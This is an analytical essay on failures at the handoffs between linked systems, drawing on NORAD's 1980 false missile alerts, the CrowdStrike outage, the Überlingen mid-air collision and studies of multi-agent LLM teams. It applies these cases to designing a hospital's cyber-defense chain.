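The handoffs take only 1.5 of the 17.5 seconds in the hospital's chain, but a defense can fail there even when all four systems do their own jobs correctly. A message may change on the way, arrive in a format the receiver doesn't expect, or arrive intact but reach people who have no authority to act on it. Two senders may give one receiver opposite orders. A message may also never arrive, as happened before the Flight 752 shootdown.

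### Zeros that turned into missiles

In 1980 NORAD's computers in Colorado analyzed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. NORAD constantly sent messages over the lines to confirm that they were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles.

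According to Hart and Goldwater, the fault was in a multiplexer, a device that put the finished analysis into message form. One of its chips began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different false numbers. The computer that analyzed the data had made no mistake. Their account and a NORAD chronology from the following month give this sequence for the early hours of June 3, in Eastern time.

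| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
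| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

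SAC's duty controller was following instructions that required him to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts had different numbers on their screens. The officers could see the odd sequence in the corrupted messages, but they needed direct lines from the sensors and a telephone to learn the other two facts. An authorizer whose only information is a message from Assessment would have no sensor lines and no way to call the other command posts.

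NORAD's staff could assure SAC that there was no attack, but they could not explain SAC's display because they had no way to see what their own equipment was transmitting.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people recognized the error before anyone took an irreversible step. They also thought it prudent to start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. But procedure then prolonged the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, the conference had its own checklist, which led to the launch of the Pacific Command's aircraft. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012),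 the aircraft took off after the warning had turned out to be false and stayed in the air for several hours. The officers had procedures for escalating a warning but apparently none for declaring that they didn't believe the display.

On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false attack warning appeared again. SAC started its bombers' engines again, although the earlier false alarm had just shown that this display could be wrong. The conference on the alarm ended four minutes after the first false numbers appeared. SAC had a separate procedure and took another 13 minutes to end its own alert.

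The chip is probably the right explanation, but it doesn't explain every number displayed. A chip that writes 2s over zeros would produce displays of 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 that the backup post in Maryland briefly displayed on May 28 or the 6 that the Pentagon displayed on June 6. Defense Secretary Harold Brown also told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip, which cost 46 cents, fail again in tests. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. That explanation is more useful because some cheap part will eventually fail.

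NORAD's repairs followed the same reasoning. It added software that tracked each message as it was prepared and confirmed that the output matched the input. It installed a display of its own transmissions and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning was sent. Its commander began to release all outgoing warnings personally, which protected against faulty equipment but meant that one more person had to act before a real warning could go out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's numbers with the sensors' own data before alerting the bombers. The command posts also set up a permanent telephone conference.

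The most instructive repair turned the routine message into an ordinary line test with no missile numbers in it, so that a fault would only garble a test. The old message was a safeguard, but a fault in any of the millions sent could produce a false attack warning. If NORAD sent one message a second, it sent 31.5 million a year, and a fault in one out of every ten million would produce about three false warnings. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its equipment sent out false data of some kind two or three times a year.

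### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's security software includes a sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computer and looks for signs of attack. To keep up with new attack methods, the company sends out small files of detection rules, which the sensor applies without any change to its own code. The rules must therefore be in a format the sensor can read.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read a 21st value.

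On July 19 the company sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read that field, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed too. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Ten days later about 99% of the sensors were online again.

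CrowdStrike checked its rules before sending them. A program called the Content Validator passed the two new rules because it compared them with the definition, which also listed 21 fields. The engineers had written the rules with a tool built on the same definition, so both programs used the wrong number of fields for the sensor. The company's 12 automated test cases and stress test also missed the error, because they all let the 21st field match anything.

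All of this happened inside one company's product, between parts written by its own engineers. A hospital that buys four services from four vendors would have more places for such a mismatch, and the mismatch might be harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an update makes Authorization expect a field stating whether a patient depends on the machine, but Assessment still sends the old format without it. If Authorization treats the missing value as a no, it will approve isolating an intensive care monitor, and every log will look normal.

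CrowdStrike's build software now compares the number of fields in a rule type with the number the sensor supplies, and the sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it. New tests put a real value in each field in turn. Updates now go first to a small group of computers and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when to receive them. Releasing in stages is the most valuable of these changes because it would have limited the damage even if every other check had failed. However, the computers updated last wait longer for protection against a new attack.

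### Climb and descend

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing cargo jet flying north were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At that altitude, it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before closest approach and orders them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that they order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

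*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), and the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstruct the last minute before the collision. Fifty seconds before impact, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later the controller noticed the conflict and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after that, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

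The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS order to descend. The Tupolev was already descending when its copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know TCAS had told the crew to climb, repeated his instruction to descend and told them to expect the other aircraft from the right, when it was coming from the left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

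Either the controller's order or the TCAS orders would probably have worked alone. When the aircraft collided, the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original altitude, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed underneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, as TCAS ordered, they would have moved apart even faster. The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

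The crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a reader could easily take to mean that the controller comes first. The German investigators concluded that TCAS must have priority because it is a backup. It issues an order only when the controller's separation of the aircraft has already failed, and by then there is no time to ask anyone.

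TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, so the controller depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported its instruction 13 seconds before the collision. The controller missed the report because two transmissions overlapped and he was handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency at another workstation.

Other safeguards were also missing that night. Maintenance work on the radar system had switched off the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen, and he didn't know that it was off. The second controller was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his own screen two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate first with the responsible controller,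 whom he could not reach.

A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had been a warning. A controller confused two flight numbers and ordered a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, while TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, ordered it to climb. The crew obeyed the controller and descended toward the same altitude as a DC-10 that was following its own TCAS order to descend. The crews saw each other and swerved in time, but nine people on the 747 suffered serious injuries. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

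The same conflict could occur at the hospital without any emergency. Suppose Actuation closes the radiology workstation's port at 3:10, and at 3:11 the IT department's maintenance software, which restores any port that goes down, opens it again. Both programs are working as their designers intended. If Actuation checked the port only at 3:10, the rest of the defense would continue to treat the workstation as isolated after it was reconnected.

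### Detected on seventeen nights

During the drone flights over Langley in December 2023, the information was correct and reached people who could read it. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base had no way to establish the drones' intent and no one with the authority to act. Speed would not have helped, because the base had more than two weeks between the first night and the last to decide who could respond.

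The two problems Gopalaswamy and Dant describe can reinforce each other. If the rules for a response require evidence of hostile intent, and the sensors can show only a drone flying past, Assessment will never produce the result that Authorization needs. Every system then works as designed, but no response is ever authorized. Gopalaswamy and Dant mention the case in a couple of lines of an opinion article and don't trace who asked whom for permission, so it is better evidence that the gap existed than of what caused it.

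They contrast Langley with an attack the following month on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. An attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and the explosion killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. They classify this as a failure to tell hostile drones from friendly ones, which more authority would not have fixed. Loosening the rules of engagement in response to both cases would solve Langley's problem, but a base like Tower 22 might then shoot down its own drones.

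To look for gaps in authority before an attack, the hospital can list every situation that Assessment can hand over. Assessment might have four outcomes: attack, harmless, uncertain, or no answer in time. If the hospital has four classes of machine (office, clinical, intensive care and leased) and different day and night staff, that makes 4 × 4 × 2, or 32 combinations. For each one, the staff write down who decides, which responses that person or system may approve, and what happens if nobody answers.

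Most of the 32 combinations are easy to assign, but some will have no name beside them. An uncertain result about a leased scanner at night is a likely example, since the manufacturer's office is closed and the rules may only cover confirmed attacks. The list also goes out of date when machines are added. A fifth class of machine adds eight combinations, and nobody will notice that they have no name unless someone has the job of checking.

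### How teams of AI agents fail

The cases so far involve people and conventional software. For teams of language models, the best-known catalogue of failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They tested teams of AI agents, built with several popular programs, on tasks such as writing software and solving mathematics problems. Experts then read the records and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups.

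A little over 40% of the failures came from the way people specified or designed the system, for instance agents that repeated finished steps or didn't recognize when a task was complete. About a third arose between agents, and the remaining fifth or so came from missing or faulty checks of the result. In one failure between agents, an agent learned that a login required a phone number as the user name but did not pass this on. The agent in charge kept trying to log in with the wrong user name and never asked why the login failed.

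*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent teams on equal budgets, across 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. Teams whose agents worked independently and combined their answers without checking them multiplied errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Teams with a coordinator that reviewed the agents' work multiplied errors 4.4 times. A coordinated team did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which it could divide into parallel parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

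The last result looks discouraging for a split defense, which is a sequence of dependent steps. But these teams divided a job among similar agents to do it better, and the researchers scored how much of the job got done. The hospital divides its defense so that no system can act alone, and would accept some loss of performance in return. Neither study measured how many harmful actions the division prevented.

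The error factors don't transfer either. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent would have to fail fewer than 6% of its tasks for a team to fail 17.2 times as many, and the single agents in these tests failed much more often than that. They also come from office-type work with no attacker, where agents wrote to each other in free text and a wrong answer did little harm. Fixed message fields might reduce misunderstandings in a defense system, but an attacker who chooses the worst moment would cause more. Neither study covered anything like the hospital's stream of almost entirely harmless events.

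A list of things to test does carry over. The agent that did not share what it had found about the login had no field for reporting it and no rule requiring it to do so. A designer can give every system in the chain a way to report that a request is impossible as written, and can test whether the previous system acts on the report.

### Repairs that follow from the cases

NORAD's engineers added a cyclic redundancy check to its messages. The check is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver calculates again. A simplified version divides the message by a fixed number and sends the remainder along. With a divisor of 7, the message 000 has a remainder of 0. If a fault changes it to 200, the receiver gets a remainder of 4 and rejects the message. A change to 203 would go undetected because 203 is divisible by 7, and so would about one random error in seven.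 With a 16-bit check number, about one random error in 65,536 goes undetected. If the equipment corrupted three messages a year, one would go undetected about every 22,000 years.

Where the sender calculates the check number matters even more. If the multiplexer had calculated it after the chip wrote the 2s, the number would have matched the false message. The system that produces a result has to calculate the check number, and the system that finally uses the result has to verify it. The same applies to the digital signatures on the hospital's approvals, which don't protect against a port number that was already wrong when Authorization signed.

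A check number only detects changes made in transit, so it can't catch a mismatched format. To catch one, each message needs a version number and a count of its fields, which the receiver compares with those its own code uses. If Assessment discards alerts it can't read, an attacker can hide by choosing a user name that garbles the alert. The hospital should instead send unreadable alerts to a person, with a limit on how many can arrive at once so that an attacker can't flood the staff with them.

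The next repair is to let the sender see what the receiver got. NORAD's new display showed what it was transmitting, which would have revealed the 2s. A reply from the receiver is stronger because it also reveals errors on the line and in the receiver's equipment. If Authorization approves closing port 14 and Actuation replies that it is about to close port 15, Authorization can stop it.

If each reply takes as long as the message it answers, replies at all three handoffs would add 1.5 seconds to the hospital's 17.5. Most systems don't have to wait for a reply, though. Assessment, for example, can start work as soon as an alert arrives and stop if Detection reports a difference. Only Actuation should wait before it acts, which would add half a second.

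The Tupolev's crew in the Überlingen collision understood both the controller's order to descend and the TCAS order to climb, so replies confirming the orders would not have prevented the collision. They needed a rule for which order to follow, and the other crew had to follow the same rule. The BFU, which investigated the collision, recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller orders, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never maneuver in the opposite direction to a TCAS order. A crew that doubts a TCAS order may then decline to follow it, but the other crew can still rely on them not to do the opposite. The BFU also recommended sending TCAS orders to the controller automatically.

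The hospital could adopt the same rule for its machines. Once Actuation has isolated a machine under a valid approval, no other program may reconnect it, even if that program's records show the port as faulty. The program can raise an alert instead. Only Authorization, the expiry time or a named member of the clinical staff can end the isolation. The hospital should not simply follow the latest order, because an attacker can always send another. Any rule of precedence gives attackers a reason to take over the highest authority, so the clinical override should only be able to restore a patient's equipment.

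Someone also has to be responsible for the connections between systems. GAO found that eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had worked on NORAD's computer system, and an Air Force review had found the attempts to integrate the separately developed parts inadequate. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to manage the warning system's equipment, while keeping the judgment of an attack separate from the response. They found no evidence that divided management had contributed to the June alarms, so the argument for a single manager rests more on general reasoning than on those incidents. For Golden Dome, Gopalaswamy and Dant propose that a neutral integrator build the decision link with an open interface, because a company that owned the link would become a single point of failure and gain leverage over the government. The hospital could name one engineer who controls the message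 formats and the list of 32 combinations, and who has no credentials for any of the four systems.

Joint exercises test how systems work together, which separate tests cannot do. The components involved in CrowdStrike's 2024 outage had passed their own tests. In the 2002 Überlingen collision, the Tupolev's crew had completed training on TCAS, the collision avoidance system, but no simulator available to them had it, so they had never practiced following its instructions. The Zurich control center had not coordinated its maintenance work with neighboring centers, so it did not know what they would do if the phones were down.

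In a useful exercise, the hospital would put an unusual value in every field, cut each link in turn, and issue opposite orders about the same machine. It would also submit an alert that Assessment can't resolve, to see who decides. Finally, it would practice ending a false alarm, because the officers in June 1980 recognized theirs long before they managed to stop responding to it.

Exercises can be mistaken for real attacks. In November 1979, test data got into NORAD's live computers and appeared as an attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officials had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test facility away from the live system. The hospital can rehearse most failures on a copy of its network, but it has to test the real links on the live network. For those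 live tests, it can put a signed mark on each false alert that makes Actuation stop just before closing the port. The key for signing that mark needs as much protection as the key for approvals, because an attacker who had it could label a real attack as an exercise.
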